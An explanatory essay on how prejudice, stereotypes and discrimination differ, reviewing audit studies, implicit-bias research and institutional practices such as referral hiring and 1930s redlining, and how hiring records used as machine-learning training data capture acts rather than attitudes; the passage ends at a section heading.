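# Prejudice and Discrimination: How Attitudes, Acts and Institutions Shape the Data That Machine Learning Learns From

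## What prejudice, stereotypes and discrimination are

Prejudice is an attitude, usually a negative one, toward people because of the group they belong to. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like. Discrimination is behaviour by a person or an institution that disadvantages people because of their group. Rules that disadvantage one group by favouring another may also count as discrimination, though scholars and courts disagree about this. Much of the research concerns race, but people also face all three because of their sex, religion, nationality, caste, age or social class.

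People often use "prejudice", "stereotype" and "discrimination" interchangeably. Distinguishing them has become more useful now that employers, banks, police forces and hospitals record their decisions, and engineers use those records to build software that helps make later ones. The records contain many acts but almost no information about attitudes. Anyone studying what the software has inherited from past decisions therefore has to ask whether an attitude lay behind an act and, if so, how much the act reveals about it.

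Prejudice, stereotypes and discrimination can all appear in a single conversation. Brown (1995), in the social psychology textbook *Prejudice*, describes a scene that two reporters secretly filmed in Bristol in the mid-1980s for a BBC documentary. Geoff Small, who is Black, viewed a flat and asked how the landlord would choose a tenant. The landlord said he would see everyone who came and then telephone. Ten minutes later Tim Marshall, who is white, viewed the same flat, and the landlord told him that the earlier visitor would not get it because he "might create problems". The landlord's wariness of Black tenants is prejudice, his belief that they are more likely to cause trouble is a stereotype, and his refusal to let the flat to Small is discrimination. Small saw none of this during his own visit, when the landlord was polite to him.

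### Attitudes and beliefs

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the Harvard social psychologist Gordon Allport defined prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". He added that a person may feel or express it, and may direct it at a whole group or at an individual as a member of that group. Most textbooks start from this definition, and Sibley and Barlow (2016) note that many later ones have adopted his wording.

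Brown accepts most of it but wants to drop "faulty". A belief can be called faulty only if someone can check it, and nobody has a measure of how far a group of people "creates problems". Even if a measure existed and showed more trouble in flats with Black tenants, poverty or provocation by white neighbours might explain the figure, and the landlord's feeling would be no less hostile with a statistic to support it. Groups also describe the same trait in different words, so that what one group calls thrift another calls stinginess, and no fact settles which word is right. Brown also worries that defining prejudice as irrational from the start keeps researchers from asking whether it can be rational, since some people may gain from their prejudices.

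Stereotypes raise a similar difficulty about truth, because a person can hold one as a habit of assumption without believing it as a fact about the group. *The Psychology of Stereotyping* contains an imaginary dialogue about a woman called Janice, who knows that most gay men are not effeminate but still assumes that each gay man she meets is. A stereotype also need not be hostile. Open Oregon's *What is Prejudice?* gives the example that boys are better at maths and girls at reading, which flatters each sex at the other's expense.

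Some psychologists count a tendency to act as part of any attitude. In *Prejudice as a Social Attitude* (2025), a Le Moyne College lecture outline, prejudice becomes discrimination once that tendency takes effect. Brown goes further and includes discriminatory behaviour in his definition of prejudice, though he grants that feelings, beliefs and conduct may be only loosely connected. His definition has a serious drawback, because it makes an employer who turns away Jewish applicants purely to please customers prejudiced by definition, and it then no longer makes sense to ask whether prejudice caused the refusal.

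Definitions also differ on whether prejudice must be negative. EBSCO's reference article *Prejudice and stereotyping* includes prejudice in favour of a group as well as against one. Brown admits to a fondness for everything Italian and sets such cases aside as harmless. Some favourable prejudices do harm, however. A manager who thinks of women as gentle and in need of protection may keep them off the better-paid night shift, so they earn less even though he feels none of the antipathy Allport described.

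### Conduct

In *The Sociology of Discrimination*, the sociologists Pager and Shepherd (2008) define discrimination by what people do and do not presume that it has a single cause. Prejudice, stereotypes or a racist ideology may motivate it, but an act can be discriminatory without any of them.

The United Nations' *The Main Types and Causes of Discrimination* (1949), a memorandum for a body of its human rights commission, already described discrimination as outward conduct and more than a subjective attitude. It first traces discriminatory acts to prejudice, but then allows that they may rest only on calculated interest or a wish to exploit, and that discriminatory practices may themselves breed prejudice by teaching people whom to look down on. It concludes that law can suppress the acts, but only education can change the attitudes.

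Discrimination is conduct, so researchers can count it without asking anyone's opinion. Brown reports British research from the 1960s in which three testers of similar age, appearance and qualifications approached the same 40 employers. One tester was West Indian or Asian, one a white Hungarian and one a white Englishman. Social scientists call this design, in which matched applicants differ only in group membership, an audit study. The West Indian or Asian tester was told there was no vacancy at 37 firms, the Hungarian at 23 and the Englishman at 10. These counts don't show whether a particular manager disliked West Indians, expected his customers to, or was following an order from head office.

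### Merton's four types

The American sociologist Robert Merton drew up a table of the possible combinations in a 1949 essay, which he reprinted in *Sociological Ambivalence and Other Essays* (1976). He sorted people by whether they believed in what he called the American creed and whether they acted on it. The creed is the principle that everyone has a right to justice, freedom and opportunity, whatever their race, religion or ethnic origin. The two employers below are his examples. The churchman comes from *Prejudice and discrimination* (Sithole, 2025), a summary of Merton's scheme, and the landlord is invented.

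| | Does not discriminate | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| **Not prejudiced** | "All-weather liberal": a landlord who lets to the first applicant able to pay, whoever it is | "Fair-weather liberal": an employer with nothing against Jews who hires none because "it might hurt business" |
| **Prejudiced** | "Fair-weather illiberal": an employer hostile to Black workers who stops turning them away once a state commission enforces the law | "All-weather illiberal": a Southern Baptist leader who in 1932 refused to sit at a banquet table because a Black person was present |

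The fair-weather liberal matters most for anyone trying to infer attitudes from acts. Merton's examples act from expediency, such as an employer protecting his sales or a trade union leader who argues for racial exclusion to keep the support of powerful bigots in his union. Others discriminate out of obedience, as when a letting agent who bears Asian tenants no ill will sends none to a client who has told him not to. The tenants lose the flat just as they would if he hated them. Merton also includes people who keep quiet for fear of losing esteem, and Sithole applies this to white South Africans who were not prejudiced but stayed silent about apartheid while benefiting from it. Silence may help a discriminatory system to last, but it is hard to call it discrimination in the same sense as turning an applicant away.

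The fair-weather illiberal is prejudiced but is kept from discriminating, usually by law, though Merton also mentions the businessman who finds a profitable market among people he despises. Profit can therefore discourage discrimination as well as encourage it. Merton expected the fair-weather illiberal to go back to discriminating as soon as the pressure lifted, whereas the fair-weather liberal, who feels guilty about discriminating, might stop after spending enough time among committed liberals. Two towns with the same amount of discrimination could therefore need quite different remedies.

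Merton offered this as a classification and said that the data to support firm advice did not exist. He did not know how many people were of each type. His summary, that "attitudes and overt behavior vary independently", claims more than the table can support. The four combinations are possible whether the link between prejudice and discrimination is strong, weak or absent, so only measurement can show how close it is. The United Nations memorandum held that the two usually reinforce each other.

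Real people also fit the table imperfectly. The Bristol landlord was prejudiced and he discriminated, which makes him an all-weather illiberal in Merton's terms. But Merton's all-weather illiberal is a bigot without shame, and the landlord gave an embarrassed laugh and hid his decision from the person it affected.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

The people who discriminate in Merton's table all know, more or less, whom they are turning away. Sithole credits Merton with widening the concept of discrimination to include unintentional and institutional forms, but that fits Merton's four types poorly, since guilt over a known wrong defines the fair-weather liberal. Pager and Shepherd cover the unintended cases by distinguishing differential treatment, in which someone treats individuals unequally because of their race, from disparate impact, in which everyone faces the same rules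 but the rules favour one group.

A warehouse firm in a town with many Asian residents might have a nearly all-white staff. If its recruiter throws away application forms with Asian names on them, that is differential treatment. A small British study that Brown cites found something similar in medicine, where hospitals were twice as likely to shortlist a doctor with an English-sounding name as a closely matched doctor with an Asian one.

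Now suppose that the recruiter reads every form fairly, but the firm considers only applicants recommended by a current employee. Of 100 white applicants, 40 know someone at the warehouse who recommends them, compared with 10 of 100 Asian applicants. The same rule applies to everyone, but it excludes a larger share of the Asian applicants. This is called disparate impact, and it can occur without ill will from the recruiter, the employees who recommend their friends, or whoever wrote the rule.

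A gap in outcomes does not by itself prove either kind of discrimination. In *Sociology of Racism*, Clair and Denis distinguish racial discrimination (unequal treatment) from racial inequality (unequal outcomes in income, education or health). Inequality can have other causes, and part of the legal and philosophical debate over disparate impact is about when a gap produced by a neutral rule should count as discrimination.

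Institutional discrimination is disadvantage that an organisation's rules or a country's laws produce, regardless of what the people applying them think. The warehouse's recommendation rule is a small example, since it would have the same effect if the firm replaced its recruiter with a kinder one.

### What a model learns from

Suppose the warehouse firm now wants software to sort its applications. It has kept a file on past applicants, five of whom appear here. The firm has never recorded anyone's ethnicity, but most of the town's Asian residents live in the south.

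| Applicant | Years of experience | Postcode area | Recommended by an employee | Recruiter's rating of the form (1–5) | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | North | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| B | 2 | North | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| C | 7 | South | No | 3 | No |
| D | 5 | South | No | 2 | No |
| E | 3 | North | Yes | 4 | Yes |

In machine learning, a model is a rule for making predictions that a computer works out from past examples, rather than one a programmer writes. These examples are the training data, here the five rows (a real file would have thousands). The model's inputs are its features, here experience, postcode, recommendation and rating. The outcome it learns to predict is the label, here the last column. The computer looks for a way of combining the features that reproduces the labels as closely as possible, then applies it to new applicants whose last column is still empty.

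In this file, experience is a poor guide to who got a job. The two rejected applicants had more experience on average than the three the firm hired. Postcode and recommendation each match the hiring column exactly, so a model could rely on either to predict hiring.

Postcode is also a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. A model that favours applicants from the north will mostly favour white applicants, even though the file doesn't record race. The label is a less obvious proxy. The firm wants to know who would make a good warehouse worker, but it has only recorded whom it chose.

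No column here records an attitude, and almost none does in real files. The recruiter's rating comes closest because dislike could have lowered it, but so could bad spelling or a missing reference, and giving a rating is itself an act. The hiring and recommendation columns record acts by the firm and its staff, respectively. Experience and postcode are facts about the applicants, though experience depends partly on which earlier employers were willing to hire them.

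The entry for Applicant C lists seven years' experience and a rejection. It would be the same if the recruiter disliked Asians, if he liked them but feared that hiring one would hurt the firm's sales, or if he applied the recommendation rule without thinking about it. It would also be the same if the firm had no job to fill when C applied.

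## How well attitudes predict discriminatory acts

Merton allowed for employers who discriminate without prejudice and for prejudiced employers who don't discriminate, but he had no figures for how common either was. To get such figures, a researcher has to measure an attitude and an act separately and compare them. Psychologists and sociologists have done this since the 1930s, and their results depend heavily on how they measure each.

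### What people say and what they do

In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and he expected hotels and restaurants to turn his companions away. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited did. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask each one whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not.

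LaPiere's study can't show that attitudes have little to do with behaviour, though many readers took it as evidence of that. Almost half the establishments never answered his letter. The person who did answer may not have been the clerk who had served the couple, and the letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the clerk had met two particular travellers accompanied by a white American. LaPiere showed that the establishments' answers differed from how they had treated the couple, but because 250 of the 251 places had served them, he could not show whether the more hostile places were more likely to refuse a guest.

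Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, object to the usual reading for a different reason. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so they see the gap as one between the hoteliers' true attitudes and their questionnaire answers. They argue that LaPiere mainly wanted to warn against assuming that such answers lead to behaviour in a specific situation. The warning is sound, but their definition has the same drawback as Brown's, because it automatically counts any clerk who serves a Chinese couple as tolerant. Most later researchers have treated questionnaire answers or test scores as measures of attitude and asked how well they predict conduct.

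*The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) points out that nobody could repeat LaPiere's study today. A later American audit study, Pager's *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), made a similar comparison possible under much tighter control. Pager sent four male college students, two Black and two white, to apply in person for entry-level jobs in and around Milwaukee. The white pair visited 150 employers and the Black pair visited another 200. At each one, one member of the pair reported a conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute and 18 months in prison. The two swapped roles every week so differences in charm or manner between them would cancel out.

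Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a criminal record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14% and about 5%. White applicants who said they had been in prison for a drug offence were therefore called back at least as often as Black applicants with no record.

Pager and another sociologist, Lincoln Quillian, then surveyed the same employers by telephone and published the comparison in 2005. Employers who said they were more likely to hire an ex-offender had been no more likely to call one back. Employers also gave much the same answers whether the interviewer described a Black or a white ex-offender, although their callbacks had differed sharply by race.

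The Milwaukee employers sounded open to hiring people with convictions but rarely called them, whereas LaPiere's hoteliers were hospitable despite their hostile answers. Researchers therefore can't correct a survey by assuming that people always sound more tolerant than they are. The Milwaukee employers also had a reason to sound willing, because Wisconsin law let them consider a conviction only if it was closely related to the job.

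### Pooling the studies

Meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, gives a better idea of how strong the link usually is than two famous mismatches can. The usual measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two things show no tendency to rise or fall together. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure (how much people differ on it) that the other accounts for. If hostility and refusing tenants had a correlation of 0.3, hostility would account for 9% of the variance in refusals.

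*Legitimating racial discrimination* (Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken, 2008) pooled 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination and found a moderate relationship overall. Emotions toward a group were twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. Emotions were related to both observed and self-reported discrimination, whereas beliefs were related only to self-reported discrimination.

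That last result counts against explaining discrimination mainly by stereotypes. A landlord who tells an interviewer that Black tenants cause trouble may also say that he would refuse them, because he wants to sound consistent or to justify himself. If his beliefs were driving his conduct, they should also help to predict what he does when a Black tenant applies. In these 57 studies, beliefs did not help to predict what people did, though a pooled correlation can't rule out that they matter in particular settings.

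### The Implicit Association Test

People can hide attitudes they are ashamed of when they answer questionnaires. Psychologists introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in the late 1990s to try to get around this by measuring how quickly people sort faces and words. These appear on a screen one at a time, and the test-taker sorts each by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for Black faces and unpleasant words, and the other is for white faces and pleasant words. In another round, the pairings change, so Black faces share a key with pleasant words.

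Most people are faster in the first arrangement. The D-score is the difference between a person's average reaction times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of their times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 820 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 120/300, or 0.4. Researchers usually interpret the faster pairing as matching an association the person already has.

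The idea of implicit prejudice spread quickly. In *Popularity as a Poor Proxy for Utility*, Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) traced the first use of the phrase in a database of psychology research to 1997, and by the time they wrote, it was familiar in courtrooms and boardrooms. But there is still dispute about what implicit bias tests measure. In *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*, Dolan (2026) explains that sceptics suggest the scores may reflect knowledge of a culture's stereotypes more than personal prejudice.

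The score also depends on how carefully people answer. Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* describes a reanalysis by Kyle LaFollette and colleagues of tests taken by more than 115,000 people. They separated how easily each person reached the right answer from how certain the person wanted to be before pressing a key. Caution was a major influence on scores, and people tended to be more cautious in the round with the unfamiliar pairings. Two people can therefore get the same score when one finds the pairing difficult and the other is just avoiding mistakes.

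Frederick Oswald and colleagues pooled studies of the Implicit Association Test in 2013 and found an average correlation of about 0.15 between scores on the race test and discriminatory behaviour, no better than for simple questionnaires. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues analysed 217 research reports in 2019 and found an average of about 0.1, with large differences between studies. Squaring these correlations shows that test scores explain only about 1% or 2% of the variance in behaviour, which is far too little to tell which of two recruiters will discriminate.

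The test's defenders have two replies. The first is that a small bias can add up to a large disadvantage if many people act on it in many decisions. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that scores affect behaviour, which correlations alone can't show. *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?* (2021) acknowledges a similar objection, which draws on a meta-analysis of attempts to change people's scores.

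The second reply is that errors in individual scores largely cancel out when averaged across a region. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, a review by proponents of the test, emphasises a robust association between regional levels of bias and socially significant outcomes. Such averages could help to compare places, but they can't show that the people with high scores are the ones who discriminate, because a region's history of segregation might produce both the scores and the outcomes.

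### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

By the 2020s the two sides were interpreting much the same evidence differently. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) organised an adversarial collaboration, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, with 2,114 white Americans. Researchers who disagree design this kind of study together, so that neither side can easily dismiss the result. Mitchell and Tetlock, both long-standing critics of the IAT, were co-authors.

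Each participant took four indirect tests, answered four self-report measures of racial attitudes and completed four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. The indirect tests included the standard IAT and a version with only Black faces. One laboratory task involved trusting a partner with money.

The self-report measures explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained roughly another 2.5%. Asking white Americans directly what they thought therefore predicted discrimination far better than timing their reactions, even though the worry that people would conceal their attitudes had motivated the IAT.

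#### Why measurement error matters

Both percentages are much larger than anyone would get by comparing raw scores. If a person happens to be tired during one task, or misreads the instructions, the score partly reflects the accident. Such errors make two measures look less closely related than the things they measure really are. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

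Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that isn't random error. Axt and his co-authors used structural equation modelling, which estimates what several measures of the same thing have in common and then relates those common parts to each other. Correcting for random error in this way mattered a great deal in their study because the tasks that measured discrimination had weak reliability.

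Explaining 45% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. If, for illustration, the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8 and the tasks 0.3, the observed correlation would be 0.67 × √0.24, or about 0.33, and the share of variance explained would fall to 11%. The figure corrected for measurement error better describes how attitudes relate to a general tendency to discriminate, while the uncorrected figure is closer to what a firm would get if it gave a recruiter a questionnaire and tried to predict a single decision.

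The race IAT's raw correlations with the four tasks were very low. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) lists them as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, so even the highest accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

This may help to explain why self-reports predicted behavior well in the laboratory but badly in Milwaukee. Axt's team combined four measures of attitude and compared them with what four tasks had in common. Pager and Quillian had only one survey and one hiring decision for each employer, so a real relationship would have been much harder to detect.

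#### The dispute over the extra 2.5%

Critics responded while the paper was still a preprint, and objected mainly to the small contribution of the indirect tests. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, simulated 1,000 people whose single underlying racial attitude influenced their questionnaire score, reaction-time score and behaviour. The scores were related to behaviour only through that attitude. When he used both scores to predict behaviour, each still appeared to add to the prediction made from the other (the coefficients were 0.19 and 0.10, both statistically significant), because two imperfect measures of an attitude estimate it better than one does. An indirect test can therefore improve a prediction without detecting any separate, automatic form of prejudice.

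Feraco then added a general racial attitude to the model and reanalysed the real data, and the separate contribution of the indirect tests was no longer statistically significant. This reanalysis is less persuasive than the simulation because his published code tries to estimate eight unknown quantities from the six variances and covariances of the three factors it relates. The data therefore can't determine the answer without a further assumption.

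Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) makes a related criticism. Two of the four indirect tests were versions of the IAT with nearly identical procedures, so people who were good at one would tend to be good at the other whatever they thought about race. The published model treated everything the two versions shared as attitude, and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between indirectly measured and self-reported attitudes. Assuming instead that the IAT was no more valid than one of the other indirect tests raised the estimate to 0.74. On that estimate, indirect tests and self-reports largely measure the same attitude.

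None of this affects the larger finding about self-reports.

#### From the laboratory to the office

A bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply outside the laboratory. Unlike someone deciding whether to trust a stranger with money, a recruiter may have to answer to a manager, consider the legal department, follow a written policy and work with a second interviewer. These constraints could weaken the link between attitudes and acts, as they do for Merton's prejudiced employer who obeys the law. A policy that favours one group could also lead unprejudiced people to discriminate. All the authors agreed that the next step was to find out how far the results apply in organisations that hold people closely to account.

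Replication Index is more pessimistic, arguing that self-reported attitudes, too, have limited ability to predict specific acts, and that researchers would learn more by studying hiring, health care and policing directly.

### When attitudes turn into acts

An average correlation can hide situations in which attitudes matter a great deal. In a well-known study, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner asked white American students in 1989, and again about ten years later, to assess candidates for a job as a peer counsellor. The students treated Black and white candidates alike when the qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but they recommended the white candidate more often when the qualifications were mixed. A mixed record let them emphasise whichever facts suited their preference without thinking of themselves as prejudiced.

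A criminal record can serve a similar purpose. One of Pager's white testers spent nearly 45 minutes applying to a trucking company, including taking a maths test, and nobody raised any concerns. After the supervisor received the completed form, which disclosed the conviction, the secretary told him that the job had already been filled. A record reduced callbacks by a larger proportion for black testers than for white testers, which would fit employers who treated the conviction as confirming a suspicion or as an excuse. But the difference was not statistically significant across the whole sample.

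Time pressure should matter too if prejudice works partly through quick reactions that people would otherwise override, but the evidence for this is mixed. Axt's team found that indirect tests predicted discrimination better among participants who were less motivated to control prejudice and among those with weaker executive function, the mental capacity for planning and self-restraint. But Kurdi's meta-analysis had found that the IAT predicted behaviour about equally well whether or not the behaviour was easy to control.

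People may also discriminate because they follow biased advice. In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, in some cases with recommendations from a simulated AI system. People chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Prejudice doesn't explain this well, because the preference changed with the recommendations. The participants appear to have deferred to the system, much as Merton's letting agent deferred to his client.

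The setting also affects landlords. Verhaeghe, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Rental Discrimination*, a meta-analysis of field experiments, found that estate agents discriminated less by ethnic or racial origin than private landlords did. Agents usually follow more standard procedures and face stricter regulation, which may limit the influence of personal dislike. This difference did not appear for other kinds of discrimination. Results were mixed on whether there was less discrimination by telephone than by e-mail, which the team had expected because ignoring a message is easier than refusing someone in conversation.

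### What audit studies count

Verhaeghe's team pooled audit studies, most of them carried out by e-mail or online form with invented applicants. Because the applicants are matched, a difference in replies is much stronger evidence of differential treatment than a gap in ordinary rental records.

Verhaeghe and colleagues collected 475 estimates from 114 studies in 31 countries. For each estimate, they calculated a discrimination ratio, which is the minority applicants' rate of positive replies divided by the majority applicants' rate. If landlords reply positively to 40 of 100 Turkish applicants and 50 of 100 majority applicants, the ratio is 0.8, meaning Turkish applicants get 20% fewer positive replies.

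The average ratio for ethnic and racial minorities was 0.79. This average may exaggerate discrimination, because journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies produce such results more often by chance. The team tested for this by checking whether less precise studies reported more discrimination, then estimating what a perfectly precise study would find.

| Applicants facing possible discrimination | Average ratio | Ratio after correction (95% interval) |
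|---|---|---|
| All ethnic and racial minorities | 0.79 | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) |
| Arab, North African or Turkish | 0.72 | 0.77 (0.72–0.82) |
| Black, Central African or African American | 0.82 | 0.99 (0.94–1.03) |
| Eastern European and other white minorities | 0.85 | 0.82 (0.71–0.95) |
| People with a disability | 0.81 | 0.98 (0.96–1.01) |
| People of lower social origin | 0.77 | 0.86 (0.64–1.15) |

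After the correction, the overall ratio for ethnic and racial minorities is so close to 1 that it is no longer statistically distinguishable from equal treatment, but applicants with Arab, North African or Turkish names still receive about 23% fewer positive replies.

The correction for publication bias can overshoot when results vary widely between studies, and here they vary enormously, so it doesn't establish that most rental discrimination is an illusion. Two of the other checks also suggest that publication bias can't explain the whole pattern. But the uncorrected 21% disadvantage isn't a settled worldwide figure either. The evidence of discrimination is strongest for particular groups, and a single average across 31 countries hides this.

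In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) combined the rental data with similar experiments on hiring, for a total of 2,928 estimates. They found that the racial and ethnic gap in positive responses was about 15% larger in hiring than in housing, or 7% larger after allowing for publication bias. Discrimination by social origin was considerably worse in housing.

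They suggest that dislike matters more at work because employers and co-workers have to spend time with the person they hire, while landlords worry about unpaid rent and treat a low-status job as a warning sign. This may be right, but they inferred it from the pattern of replies. An unanswered e-mail doesn't show what an employer or landlord felt, and nobody in these experiments asked them.

Audit studies also provide better evidence of discrimination across a market than by any one person in it. In Milwaukee the Black and white testers never visited the same employers, so Pager could show that race affected callbacks but could not identify any employer who had treated the two races differently. Even when both applicants write to the same landlord, he may answer one and miss the other's message by accident.

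Matching applicants also removes the differences that make a neutral rule harm one group more than another, so an audit can miss that harm. Suppose researchers sent two matched testers, one white and one Asian, to the warehouse firm that considers only applicants recommended by a current employee. Neither would have a recommendation, so the firm would turn both away and the audit would record equal treatment.

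## How institutions discriminate without a prejudiced decision-maker

A warehouse that hires only on its employees' recommendations can stay almost entirely white for decades, even if nobody there is prejudiced. The people who developed the idea of institutional discrimination in the 1960s still thought that prejudice sustained such institutions.

### From institutional racism to institutional discrimination

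In *Black Power* (1967), the civil rights organiser Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton distinguished individual racism from institutional racism. They gave an example of each from Birmingham, Alabama. White terrorists who bomb a Black church commit individual racism, which television cameras can record and most people condemn. Ture and Hamilton blamed institutional racism for the deaths of 500 Black babies a year in the same city from a lack of proper food, shelter and medical care. No single person causes those deaths, and respectable people who would never plant a bomb still support the officials and institutions responsible.

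Prejudice still plays a large part in this account. Ture and Hamilton defined racism as basing decisions on race in order to subordinate a group, and wrote that institutional racism "relies on the active and pervasive operation of anti-black attitudes". Their definition doesn't easily cover an institution whose staff and supporters have no such attitudes, however unequal its results are.

Economists usually explain discrimination in one of two ways. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes a group enough to give up some profit to avoid it. In statistical discrimination, an employer knows too little about an applicant and relies on beliefs about the average member of the applicant's group. Both explanations assume that someone decides to treat people differently. In *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, Small and Pager (2020) argue that economists should also study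 institutional discrimination, in which a present-day actor's decision to discriminate "can be immaterial". Such discrimination can be organisational, arising from the practices of a firm or other body, or legal, arising from law or government policy.

Someone still has to apply the rule, and a prejudiced person may have written it or created the conditions that make it harmful. But Small and Pager argue that an unprejudiced successor who kept the rule would get much the same result. They therefore see institutions as a way for past discrimination to keep having effects after the people who practised it have left.

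### Hiring by referral

In *Rethinking racial discrimination* (2020), an interview with the American Economic Association, Small gives hiring by referral as an example of organisational discrimination. People mostly make friends within their own race, so if a firm's staff happen to be of one race, they will mostly recommend others of that race, even if none of them has any racial animus.

The warehouse shows how long this can last. Suppose that 30% of the town's residents are Asian but only 4 of the firm's 100 workers are, because a former manager refused to hire Asians. His unprejudiced successor fills each vacancy by asking a randomly chosen worker to recommend someone. White workers recommend an Asian candidate 6% of the time, and Asian workers do so 86% of the time. If *a* is the Asian share of the workforce, then:

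Asian share of new hires = 0.86*a* + 0.06(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.04, only about 9% of new hires are Asian. If a tenth of the workers leave at random each year, the Asian share of the workforce takes about 34 years to get halfway from 4% to 30%. If the new manager advertised openly and hired in proportion to the town's population, the share would get halfway in under seven years.

Large effects also appear in real firms. Pager and Shepherd cite a 2002 study by Ted Mouw of jobs that don't require a college degree. In predominantly white firms, hiring through employee referrals made a Black hire nearly 75% less likely than hiring through newspaper advertisements. Mouw controlled for firm size, city and the segregation of neighbourhoods and occupations, but firms that use referrals may differ from others in ways he couldn't measure. Referrals are also a legitimate and cheap way for employers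 to find suitable workers, but do the most harm where one group already holds most of the good jobs.

The warehouse's personnel file records who recommended each recruit, when the recruit started and how the interview went. These records can be accurate, but they contain nothing about the former manager's refusals. They also omit many of the people the rule excludes, because someone who knows the firm hires only through friends, and has no friend there, is unlikely to apply.

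### Last hired, first fired

Many employers who have to cut jobs dismiss their newest workers first. The rule protects long-serving workers and stops managers from choosing favourites. But if an employer used to exclude a group, the rule harms that group, because its members couldn't have joined until the exclusion ended.

Suppose a bus company refused to employ women as drivers until 2010. By 2020 it has 100 drivers: 60 men who joined before the change, and 20 men and 20 women who joined after it. The company then cuts 20 jobs, starting with the newest recruits, and dismisses 10 men and 10 women. Half of the women lose their jobs, compared with one in eight of the men.

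The personnel file records each driver's starting date and, for the 20 who left, redundancy as the reason. A reader of the file would see that the company had followed its rule exactly. The women's short service would look like a fact about them, although the company had made longer service impossible. Their short service could count against them again with the next employer, who may prefer drivers with more experience.

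The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Small and Pager on Alexandra Kalev's national study of 327 workplaces that cut staff between 1971 and 2002. Women and minority managers tended to lose their jobs first. The diversity of managers fell further where employers formally based the cuts on length of service or position, even after Kalev accounted for many differences between workplaces and industries. It did not fall further where employers based the cuts on individual performance reviews.

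Replacing managers' discretion with written procedures is a common remedy for prejudice, but it doesn't always prevent discrimination. It can help. Pager and Shepherd cite a 2002 study of automated underwriting, in which a computer rather than a loan officer assesses the risk of a loan. Approvals of minority and low-income clients rose by nearly 30%, and the system also predicted defaults more accurately. But a seniority rule removes discretion too, and under it the bus company's old hiring policy still affects who is laid off. Performance reviews don't depend on starting dates, but managers write them, and Pager and Shepherd report signs of racial bias in them too.

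### Redlining and federal mortgage insurance

Redlining means refusing people credit because of the racial or ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. The name comes from maps that a US government agency drew in the 1930s. During the Great Depression, about 40% of American home borrowers fell behind on their mortgages. In 1933 the federal government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which bought over a million troubled loans and refinanced them on easier terms. A year later it created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) to insure mortgages, so that lenders would not bear the loss if a borrower stopped paying.

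HOLC mapped 239 cities between 1935 and 1940 to show how risky it thought lending was in each neighbourhood. It drew on thousands of local brokers and appraisers (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021, *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*). In Cleveland, 19 estate agents helped to inspect and describe 189 areas (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023, *The HOLC Maps*). HOLC gave each area one of four grades, which a federal appraisal manual explained in 1937.

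| Grade | Colour on the map | Description in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| A | Green | "Homogeneous", and in demand in good times and bad |
| B | Blue | Like a two-year-old car, "still good" but no longer what people with money buy |
| C | Yellow | Becoming obsolete, with "infiltration of a lower grade population" |
| D | Red | The changes under way in C areas have already happened |

The agency also kept a written description of each area, on a form with a space for the percentage of Black residents. According to the description of one D area in Tacoma, Washington, it might have been a "low yellow" area if not for its Black residents and "low class Foreign families".

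The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) wrote race into its rules for insuring loans. Its 1934 manual listed the arrival of "undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the most important threats to a neighbourhood. The FHA gave a higher rating to mortgages in areas protected against such arrivals, and it could lower the rating or refuse insurance if they seemed possible during the life of the loan. By 1949 it insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

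Under these rules, a banker with no prejudice against Black families still had a commercial reason to turn them down, because an uninsured loan was riskier for the bank. His file might contain only a note that the property was ineligible for insurance. But redlining began with the prejudice of the people who shaped the rules. Fishback and colleagues quote the 1924 code of ethics of the estate agents' national association, which told members never to bring into a neighbourhood people of any race or nationality whose presence would lower property values. Redlining became institutional discrimination in Small and Pager's sense once others could carry it out without sharing that prejudice.

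### What the maps changed

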